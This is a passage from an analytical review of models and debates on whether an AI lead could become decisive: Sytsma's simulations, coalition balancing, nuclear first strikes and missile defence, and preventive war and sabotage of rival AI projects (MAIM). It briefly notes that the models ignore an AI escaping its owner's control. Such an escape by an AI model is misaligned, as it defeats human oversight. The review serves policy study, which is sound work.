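If λx is positive, the lead widens whatever the other values are. λz is always negative in Sytsma's ranges, so a positive λx makes the right-hand side negative, and the left-hand side cannot be negative.

Hardware changes the loop when the leader wants to run more AI than it has chips for. The leader learns only from AI that is actually running, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. More hardware improves the technology, better technology raises income, and income buys more hardware. The lead now widens if

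βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

The extra μ on the right is there because hardware also raises income directly, which offsets some of the follower's catching up. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader as well as slow it down, because the richer side can afford to escape the shortage first.

### The published cases

Sytsma gives parameter values for several imagined futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress runs into limits and rivals copy quickly. All three λ terms are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Because βρ (0.005) is well below λx·λz (0.0625), the gap closes, halving every three or four years.

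In the "development flywheel", technology does not improve itself and the follower copies almost as fast, with all three λ terms at −0.2. The gap still widens because β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81, while λx·λz is 0.04.

The hardware condition matters most in a third case, the "stable gap".

| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 is below 0.0625 | 0.0005 is below 0.06 | The gap closes |
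| Stable gap | 0.08 is above 0.0225 | 0.01 is below 0.015 | The gap closes only because hardware is scarce |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 is above 0.04 | 0.09 is above 0.02 | The gap widens |

A lead can last for decades even while the follower is catching up. In the stable-gap case with scarce hardware, half of the lead would remain after about 32 years, and the follower's government would reasonably call that durable.

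How fast the gap widens varies just as much. With plentiful hardware, the flywheel doubles the logarithmic gap about once a year, so a leader twice as rich as its rival becomes four times as rich after one year, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. With scarce hardware, each of those steps takes about four and a half years, which gives the rival more than a decade to respond instead of almost no time.

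### What 4,000 runs produced

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. About 21 percent of the runs converged, meaning the gap would eventually close. In 51 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. To open a gap that size, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. By comparison, China outgrew the United States by roughly eight points a year in the 2000s.

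The other 28 percent of runs are counted as producing a decisive economic advantage because the gap was still widening, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich. France and Germany have differed by about that much without either dominating the other. So in about half of all runs, the leader either lost its advantage or ended up with one that few governments would find frightening.

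| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

*Averages of the published results for fast and slow investment.*

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how often the gap closed. Whether a lead widens depends on the feedback terms, and the head start determines how far it has widened by year 20.

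Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive λx, meaning that technology improved itself. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone. According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest run with self-improving technology took about three years.

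Sytsma says the flywheel is rare because its condition seldom holds while hardware stays plentiful. The condition itself is easy to meet. With the published ranges, βρ exceeds λx·λz in about 86 percent of the draws with a negative λx, but a hardware shortage stops the flywheel in almost all of them.

### How much comes from the assumptions

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values, which make technology self-improving, cover 62.5 percent of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were set up this way. Dividing the published counts by the number of runs of each kind gives a clearer picture than the overall average.

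| Technology | Approximate runs | Gap closes | Widens but stays below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves itself (λx above 0) | 2,500 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| Does not (λx below 0) | 1,500 | 56% | 38% | 5% |

The result that about half of runs end in extreme dominance is therefore mostly an average of 78 percent and 5 percent, with weights that depend on a range Sytsma chose. Someone who gives self-improving technology a 30 percent chance should expect a 100-fold gap in about 27 percent of cases, and someone who gives it a 10 percent chance should expect that gap in about 13 percent. Eth and Davidson's estimate of a 30 to 60 percent chance of a software intelligence explosion is probably too high to use here, because λx is positive only if such an explosion also outpaces the follower's copying.

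Sytsma reports that the results barely change when the threshold is a 50-fold gap instead of a 100-fold one, or when capital's share of income is much lower. Those checks are useful, but they don't change the range that most affects the results.

Sytsma calculated the upper limit of that range from the growth of software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make progress four times as fast, adding three times the old rate. Sytsma also assumed that half of software progress would count towards technology in general, and that copying would leave the leader with a quarter of its extra speed. The limit is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down to 0.5. If copying left the leader only a tenth of its extra speed, the limit would be 0.21 and about 41 percent of draws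 would be self-improving instead of 62.5 percent. METR's findings on Anthropic are evidence about the speed-up but not about how much of it rivals copy.

The calculation also sets λx to an estimate of how much faster the leader's technology grows than the follower's, but the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two rates match only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. At a gap of 3, or 20 times as good, a λx of 0.5 makes the gap grow by 1.5 a year, three times the rate Sytsma derived. At gaps smaller than 1, the model widens the lead too slowly. The equations may therefore understate how fast the lead grows early in an explosion and greatly overstate it later, when most of the 100-fold gap opens.

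The model also assumes a generous head start. Each of the head start's three terms is a yearly rate between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. Over two years, those average rates alone produce a technology gap of 1 and a deployment gap of 1. With fast investment, the leader is then more than seven times as rich as its rival before any feedback takes effect. No large economy has pulled that far ahead of its main rival in two years.

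The model also assumes that AGI can replace people at any task and that it does what its owners want. In an appendix, Sytsma lets human labour remain partly necessary and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, but that extra AI adds less to output when AI use is modest.

### What the follower can do

Sytsma tested whether a follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it acted once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and slows its research, learning from use and investment in hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and government purchasing rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

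| Policy, started at a five-fold gap | 100-fold gap avoided, self-improving technology | 100-fold gap avoided, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is very hard to stop once it is under way, while a lead built on investment is not. The finding about investment is plausible because the policy weakens several parts of the loop at once, though it comes from only about 80 runs. The finding about intelligence explosions depends a good deal on how small an effect Sytsma gave the policy. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06. The range for λx reaches 0.50, and only 12 percent of the positive values are below 0.06, so the policy could turn self-improvement into convergence in about 12 percent of those draws, close to the 11.5 percent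 in which it succeeded. The weak and medium versions show nearly the same pattern. A policy that lowered λx by 0.25 would reverse about half of those draws. The simulations do not address whether any government could do that to a rival, which would depend on chips, spies and sabotage.

Acting earlier helps most in the explosive cases, which are the hardest to avert. Strong denial averted about a quarter of them when it began at smaller gaps, and that share fell quickly as the follower waited. In the other cases, strong denial worked about equally well at any of the early starting points, so a government has more time to find out what kind of lead it faces.

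A follower may also have little it can deny the leader. If the United States leads, China cannot cut off the American supply of the best AI chips, because American companies design them and factories in Taiwan make them. China can restrict exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did in 2025. Full-stack denial is a more realistic option for the United States and its partners against a Chinese lead than for China against an American one.

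### Copying that speeds up as the gap grows

Followers usually have more to copy when they are far behind, and the economies that grew fastest after 1945, such as Japan's and China's, were among those with the most to copy. In Sytsma's equations, the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, however large the gap is. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that if followers closed a larger fraction of larger gaps, divergence would be rarer, and some gaps that grow forever in the model would instead stay finite, though very large.

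A newer model suggests that catching up could be much faster than Sytsma allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the follower's own research from what it learns from the leader, and in its model that learning closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap every month. At that rate, half of a gap would disappear in six and a half months if the leader stood still, compared with more than two years at Sytsma's fastest rate. If the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed, the gap settles at a finite size, equal to the leader's speed minus the speed of the follower's own research, divided by the 10.6 percent monthly rate. On a 100-point scale, a leader gaining three points a month against a follower whose own research gains one would end up about 19 points ahead.

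Gan's rate is inferred from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measured. These are that the follower is about six months behind and that the leader could stop for about 12 months before being overtaken. Gan also measures capability on a different scale from Sytsma. Still, the comparison shows how much the lead depends on the rate of copying. If every parameter in Sytsma's hardware condition takes its average value and λx is −0.15, the two sides are almost equal, at 0.026 and 0.028, so the lead barely changes for a century. With copying at Gan's rate, the right-hand side rises to about 0.23 and the lead closes quickly.

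*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a scenario of global competition in which no bloc can sustain accelerating AI self-improvement alone, but the leading blocs sustain it together by exchanging advances. A leader that cut off this exchange to protect its lead would also stop the acceleration that made the lead valuable. The scenario is illustrative, and a bloc with enough researchers and chips might well sustain the acceleration alone.

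### More than two countries

Sytsma's model has only two blocs and leaves out alliances, so no other state can pool chips with the follower, join the leader's market or refuse to sell machines to the leader. In the real world, these are the main ways other states could balance against a leader.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, deals with the same question for many countries. It assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, because AI lets a country turn output into more labour. A footnote in the LessWrong version gives an example. A country whose economy is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead when both grow by 3 percent a year. If both later reach a point where output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the larger economy becomes 128 times the size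 of the other.

Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade freely grow together, so the bloc with more than half of world output outgrows the rest. The United States has about a quarter, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Forethought thinks an AI lead might lift the American share above half. It points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. But Britain's share rose from about 1 percent to 8 percent over four centuries, and a small share is much easier to multiply than a large one.

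Forethought's most serious objection to its own argument is that the leader's technology would spread abroad. The leader's AI would be worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, who would use it to build robots in Germany. To keep a growing lead, Washington would have to forbid many profitable sales, and Forethought doubts it would do so without a coup or a shared ideological cause. On LessWrong, a reader objected that people could not reverse-engineer technology designed by superintelligence, or would succeed only after it was obsolete. The essay's author replied that other countries would have powerful AI of their own to help them. They agreed that the dispute depends on whether those countries would get it in time.

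If Forethought is right, λx is partly a policy choice. A leader can lower it by selling its AI everywhere or raise it by keeping its best models at home.

### How fast a growing leader escapes a coalition

A leader's faster growth also shortens the time other states have to combine. If allies can use 60 percent of their combined power, a coalition of everyone else can match a leader that holds up to 37.5 percent of the world's power. Suppose a leader starts at 30 percent and then grows 26 percent a year faster than everyone else, the average pace needed for a 100-fold gap. Its power starts at 0.43 times everyone else's, and the coalition can no longer match it once that ratio passes 0.6, a rise of 40 percent. At 26 percent a year, that takes ln(1.4) / ln(1.26), or about a year and a half.

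| Leader's extra growth each year | Allies use 60% of their power | Allies use 80% | Allies act as one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 3.8% | 9 years | 17 years | 23 years |

The last row uses a figure from another RAND model, in which economies that adopt autonomous AI agents grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster than those that limit AI to tools. With that gap, governments would have most of a decade to respond, and better coordination could add another decade or more.

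Sytsma tested interventions at a five-fold gap, which is much too late for a coalition to stop the leader. A leader that starts level with its main rival and grows 26 percent a year faster needs about seven years to become five times as rich. By then, a leader that began with 30 percent of the world's power would have 68 percent, more than everyone else combined. To stop it, other states would have had to act when its lead had grown only slightly and the danger was easiest to dispute.

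These figures treat income as power, although wealth takes time to turn into weapons. That delay would postpone the point at which the leader's forces became unmatchable, but it would give other states little extra time to decide, because their own weapons would take just as long to build.

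## Whether an AI lead can overcome nuclear deterrence

A coalition has to match a leader's power to balance it, but a single state with nuclear weapons may be able to protect itself. It only has to convince the leader that an invasion would lead to the destruction of several of the leader's own cities. Nuclear deterrence is therefore the largest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into domination over other great powers.

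### Why a weak state can survive beside a strong one

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage in return. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain keeps all its weapons on submarines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat could lose everything it hoped to gain.

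James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even explosive economic growth from AI would not let a state safely invade a rival that has nuclear missiles. Before nuclear weapons, a state could usually do the most harm to an enemy's people only after defeating the enemy's army. Nuclear missiles fly over the army, so a state that has them no longer needs as many soldiers, tanks or factories as its enemy to deter an invasion.

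Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's. Winter-Levy puts the combined economies of the United States and South Korea at about 1,000 times North Korea's. That is ten times the gap defined as extreme in Sytsma's model, yet the two allies have been unable to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

North Korea is an imperfect example of nuclear deterrence, because nobody invaded it between the armistice of 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006. It has been China's treaty ally since 1961, and its artillery can reach Seoul. Russia is a better example. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Biden sent weapons and refused to send troops, saying that a direct clash would mean a third world war.

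### A contest of risk

Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a more powerful one.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Fearon's own, shows why wealth matters so little. Suppose a state gains V if it gets its way, loses D in a nuclear war, and gains nothing if it backs down. It should stand firm only while the chance of war is below

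V / (V + D).

Suppose both sides put their loss from nuclear war, D, at 100. A leading state that wants to replace a foreign government might value that at 1, and should back down once the risk of war passes about 1 percent. That government might value its own survival at 50, and would hold out until the risk reached 33 percent. The formula doesn't include either side's income.

The leader would accept more risk if it could reduce the damage it expects to suffer. If better weapons and defences cut D from 100 to 10, it would accept a risk of 9 percent, still far below the 33 percent its target would accept. To match its target, it would have to cut D to 2.

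Deterrence also protects only what a state cares about more than its opponent does. Fearon expects that the first armies to exploit AI could take marginal territory, even from a nuclear power. Taiwan is dangerous because both China and the United States might accept a high risk of nuclear war over it.

### Destroying the weapons first

An AI leader could overcome nuclear deterrence either by destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before they are launched, which strategists call a splendid first strike, or by building a near-perfect defence against them. Rendall and colleagues cite Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. among those who fear that AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, or provide a missile shield that stops every warhead.

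The difficulty of a first strike grows with the number of weapons. Suppose a rival has 300 launchers and the attacker destroys each one independently with the same probability. Its chance of destroying them all is that probability multiplied by itself 300 times. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) provides a way to turn this chance into a decision. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack itself, the attacker breaks even when success is worth

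(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The last column below leaves out I and treats any retaliation as equally bad.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives | What success must be worth, as a multiple of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 19 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 0.35 |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.03 |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher should not attempt a disarming strike, even though that success rate would be excellent in any other kind of war. An attacker with a 99.99 percent chance might be tempted. Treating the chances as independent overstates what the attacker knows, because the worst errors would affect many launchers at once. A program that mistook one type of decoy for a real launcher would make the same mistake everywhere.

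The attacker could not measure these probabilities in advance. It could practise each part of the operation, but Fearon notes that it could not rehearse the whole against the real target, and a simulation contains only what its makers already know. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and act on it.

Disabling the networks that carry launch orders looks easier, since AI is already good at finding flaws in software. But a state can isolate its most important systems from outside networks. Fearon also expects any such damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built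 a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible after its leaders were dead.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* nonetheless concludes that deterrence would fail in a race to AGI because the loser would have no credible second strike. It reaches that conclusion by assuming that the winner dominates the loser in every domain, which Fearon disputes.

### Can a computer see everything?

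The hope of a disarming strike rests on sensor fusion, which combines data from satellites, drones, microphones and intercepted signals into one picture. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks even a superintelligent computer might not manage it. Lin (2025) gives two reasons in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book of the same name.

Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies lie. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and the data used to test that theory could be wrong too.

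The other reason is that the computation needed to interpret sensor data can grow much faster than the data itself, even though each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield. If two satellites photograph the same 20 identical trucks an hour apart, there are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair the trucks in one photograph with those in the other. Good algorithms can still find the best pairing quickly for two photographs, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more sets of reports at once.

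Lin, a Stanford researcher who admires the book, identifies two gaps in this argument. It applies to the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less computing than the best one. These points matter more for a tank battle, where a general needs a good picture, than for a disarming strike. An attacker who destroyed nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons could still lose several cities, and the defender can deliberately make the problem harder.

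The defender also knows its own forces better than the attacker does, and can use AI to test ways of hiding them. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book describes "fog-of-war machines", systems that use AI-generated images, false signals and decoys to confuse an enemy's sensors. Geist's argument is strong evidence that more computing will not make every battlefield transparent, but whether a particular country's launchers are safe depends on how well that country hides them.

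### The evidence that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the political scientists who have argued longest for the opposite view, think that advances in ordinary technology have been weakening deterrence for decades. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. They also point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every ballistic missile submarine that the Soviet Union deployed.

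Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, argues that AI is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data, which searching for submarines requires. He concedes that people have fooled early systems with false signals, but expects this to become harder as developers train the systems on more data. He writes that even the sceptics accept that commanders will be less confident that their own weapons are safe.

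Accuracy alone still would not let a state destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Press calculates that two warheads from America's land-based missiles now have about a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo, up from 79 percent in 1985. At that rate, about eight of 200 silos would survive. Attackers can now aim more warheads at each silo, which would reduce that number further, but missiles on trucks and submarines would remain. Carr and MacDonald, two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in 2018 that Lieber and Press needed much stronger evidence to show that a new era had begun.

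How many surviving weapons an attacker could tolerate is a political question. Many academics hold that victory would be meaningless if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through. American governments have long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is vastly better than losing 20. On that view, AI could matter without making a perfect strike possible, because each weapon the leading state can destroy makes its threats a little more believable.

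Small arsenals are much easier to destroy than large ones. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon would have a 5 percent chance of eliminating an arsenal of 300, but a 61 percent chance of eliminating one of 50. Lieber and Press therefore expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen. North Korea, which Fearon uses to show the strength of deterrence, has one of the smallest arsenals and would be among the first to lose its protection.

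### Stopping the missiles in flight

A missile fired from Russia or China would travel at roughly 20 times the speed of sound and reach the United States in about half an hour. Defenders have to tell warheads from decoys, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a price of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's.

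Even perfect missile defence would not stop every way of delivering a nuclear weapon. Fearon notes that Russia has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, partly because of American missile defence and withdrawal from a treaty limiting such defences. Other states could try to deliver a bomb by ship or smuggle one in.

Missile defence is more threatening when combined with a first strike. Suppose a rival has 700 warheads. A strike that destroyed 95 percent would leave 35, and a defence that stopped 90 percent of the whole arsenal would let 70 through. Together they would let only three or four through. Press thinks this combination is already becoming more plausible, because new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as older ones and let a few ships cover an area the size of a continent.

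Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) makes the best recent case that an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence. Pimpale argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors goes bankrupt first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would let the leading state build satellites and interceptors faster than a rival could build missiles.

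Pimpale's own figures suggest a smaller change. In the example, the advantage reverses when the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons equally expensive, even if the rival added no decoys. Pimpale also examines two rocket companies, where making and launching the product accounts for 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI did all the other work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale argues, however, that much of the manufacturing cost is also office work, and that components can cost far less to make than their prices suggest. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can sell for more than $100,000 and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

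Pimpale's argument also requires the rival's costs to stay high. A follower seven months behind in AI would soon be able to make its missiles more cheaply too. The lead must therefore last through years of construction, or grow as quickly as an intelligence explosion might allow.

### Countermeasures as cheap balancing

A state that feared for its deterrent could respond without building better AI. It could cover roads with netting to keep satellites from following its launchers, or build trucks that look like launchers. If every real launcher had nine convincing decoys, an attacker would have to destroy ten times as many targets. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, where no enemy navy could reach them. These forms of internal balancing would cost a small fraction of what a frontier AI industry does.

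A state can also protect its deterrent, at greater expense, by building more warheads. Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, reported that China was expanding from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700, and that the Pentagon expected at least 1,500 by 2035. An attacker that could destroy 99 percent of China's warheads would miss three or four of 350 and 15 of 1,500. Press notes that China used to accept a vulnerable force but stopped doing so as it grew more powerful, so fear of American technology may be only part of the reason for the buildup.

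Countermeasures work only if a state adopts them in time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the first submarine of America's new Columbia class will take from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. Nets and decoys take much less time, but a government has to know that it needs them. It would notice if the leading state launched thousands of satellites or interceptors, but it might not notice if that state used better software to search intelligence data it already had. Winter-Levy considers this one way a dangerous period could begin.

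The countermeasures cost little but are risky. A government that doubts it could retaliate after a nuclear attack may let junior officers launch weapons, or plan to fire as soon as its radars indicate an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that nuclear powers would then have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that states are less likely to put AI to dangerous uses in their nuclear forces when they are confident those forces would survive. A leading state that used AI to threaten its rivals' nuclear weapons could therefore make an accidental attack on its own cities more likely.

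### The limits of imagination

Fearon argues that policy cannot be debated if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, so he asks what AI could not do. He thinks it could not predict where a commander would hide a missile launcher if the commander chose the place by rolling dice, though it might still find the launcher afterwards. Nor could it make a government or an industry reorganise itself overnight. But he admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders.

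Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object to his wider reluctance to define superintelligence. They reply that being hard to conceive of does not make something improbable, and that people once found viruses hard to imagine too. On nuclear weapons, they suggest that humans guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

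Fearon's list of obstacles cannot rule out a method nobody has thought of. But because nobody knows of such a method, the leading state has little reason to count on finding one, and if it did, it would have to trust the method without a test. Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that improves known methods of searching, hacking and interception, but much weaker if the AI's abilities grow a thousandfold before rival states have decided whether to buy countermeasures such as decoys.

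### Unipolarity without domination

If deterrence holds, an AI leader could become far richer than any other state and have the best conventional forces, yet still be unable to dictate to China or Russia on matters they consider vital. The world would be unipolar by most measures, but no single state would control it, much as Monteiro describes the years after 1991. A rival that knows it is safe also has less need to match the leader's AI, which makes this arrangement more durable.

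Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The others would face the AI leader in what Fearon calls a wrestling match, and AI could make it very one-sided. American and allied forces helped to bring down the governments of Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, neither of which had nuclear weapons. But Fearon expects AI to favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under more accurate fire. A state without nuclear weapons is therefore most vulnerable in the months or years before it gets AI of its own. Armenian forces faced a similar disadvantage in 2020, when Azerbaijan used drones to help it retake territory in Nagorno-Karabakh.

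Such a state could seek a nuclear ally, but the ally would be risking war for another state's sake. In the earlier calculation, a government that values its own survival at 50 might value an ally's at only 5, and would then back down once the risk of war passed about 5 percent instead of 33. The threatened state could also try to build its own bomb, which Fearon thinks AI might make easier, but it would run the risk of attack that Monteiro describes.

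Nuclear weapons may also make it harder for other states to unite against an AI leader. Napoleon's enemies fought together partly because each of them expected to be next. China and Russia could feel protected by their own arsenals while the leader imposed its terms on countries that had none, and would have less reason to contribute to a coalition to stop it.

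## Sabotage and preventive war before the lead is complete

Nuclear weapons may protect Russia and China from an AI leader, but neither government can be sure that they would still do so after an intelligence explosion. That doubt gives both a reason to act early, while their weapons still work and the leader's best AI is unfinished. They could balance against the leader without catching up in AI, either by starting a preventive war or by damaging the leader's AI projects in the hope of avoiding one.

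### A promise nobody can enforce

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose the United States expects to be far stronger than China in five years. It could promise today not to use that strength, but no court could enforce the promise, and a later president would have good reason to demand more. China might therefore prefer fighting now, at fair odds, to a peace whose terms will keep getting worse.

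Robert Powell added in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state can compensate the declining one with yearly concessions if power shifts slowly, but if it shifts fast, even conceding everything today may not make up for the declining state's future losses.

A simple model shows how fast power can shift before it leads to preventive war. Two states compete over a stake worth 1 a year, such as influence in East Asia. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and that probability falls by D next year. War costs C, measured in years of the whole stake. The weight d is how much a government values next year relative to this one. If d is 0.9, the stake is worth 10 today, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

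By attacking now, the declining state can expect

p/(1 − d) − C.

The most the rising state can offer for peace is the whole stake for this year. If the declining state accepts and then has to fight next year at worse odds, it can expect

1 + d × [(p − D)/(1 − d) − C].

Attacking now is better when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

dD/(1 − d) > (1 − p) + (1 − d)C.

The left side is what the declining state loses by fighting later at worse odds. On the right, 1 − p is what it gains from a year of the other side's concessions, and (1 − d)C is what it saves by delaying the cost of war.

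If d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, and the declining state expects certain defeat later, then D is also 0.5. The left side is 4.5 and the right side is 0.5 + 0.1C, so the state holds back only if C is above 40, four times the value of the whole stake.

That figure is so high because, in the formula, the declining state fights a hopeless war next year. If it could give in instead, it would lose the stake but avoid the war. Attacking now would then also have to be better than keeping the stake for one year and then losing it, so 5 − C would have to exceed 1. The table shows the largest C at which a state would attack under each assumption, in years of the stake.

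| Fall in its chance of winning within a year | If it expects to fight later anyway | If it could give in later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | It never attacks | It never attacks |
| 10 points | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points | 13 | 4 |
| 50 points | 40 | 4 |

Suppose a war would cost twice what the stake is worth, so that C is 20. A government facing a 50-point fall would attack if it thought the leader would destroy it anyway, and hold back if it thought it could surrender on bearable terms. So what the leader seems likely to do with its victory can matter as much as how big the victory would be.

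Speed matters just as much. In this model, losing 50 points to a rival's AI lead could justify an attack if the loss came in one year, but never if it were spread evenly over ten.

The model assumes that D is known, although no government knows how much AI will change the odds of a war. It omits allies, the chance that the declining state catches up, and the chance that an AI escapes its owner's control. It also assumes that one side can win outright, but a nuclear power that was losing could threaten a catastrophe for both. Finally, it includes only war and peace as options, when a state could take action far short of war.

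### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang forecast that a state that sees a rival racing towards a strategic monopoly will threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to open attack if that fails. They expect that neither side would dare to make an open bid for dominance, because each could disable the other's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

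Sabotage is a form of balancing that needs no allies, so it avoids most of the quarrels and free-riding that have weakened past coalitions. It also does not require a strong AI industry. Russia, which could not build a frontier model, might still be able to interfere with someone else's.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists seven things that make nuclear deterrence stable and finds that AI sabotage lacks or may lack most of them. For example, a nuclear launch is unmistakable and early-warning systems can detect it, but AI improves gradually, and no single step is obviously the one to answer with force. David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, finds the proposal circular. States are supposed to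 use the threat of sabotage to win inspections of each other's projects, but they need something like those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics judge the idea by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, so the victim must survive an attack and know whom to punish, but sabotage requires neither because it is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. They name one red line, a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help, and expect such a project to take months or years to reach superintelligence. They add that vague red lines can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

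The reply is convincing on revenge and attribution, but not on red lines. Rivals have no everyday reason to go near the point at which a cyberattack might bring nuclear war, but AI companies move towards automated research every week because that is how they compete. Outsiders also struggle to tell how far the companies have got. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's staff could estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less to go on. This poor visibility is Jason Ross Arnold's central objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

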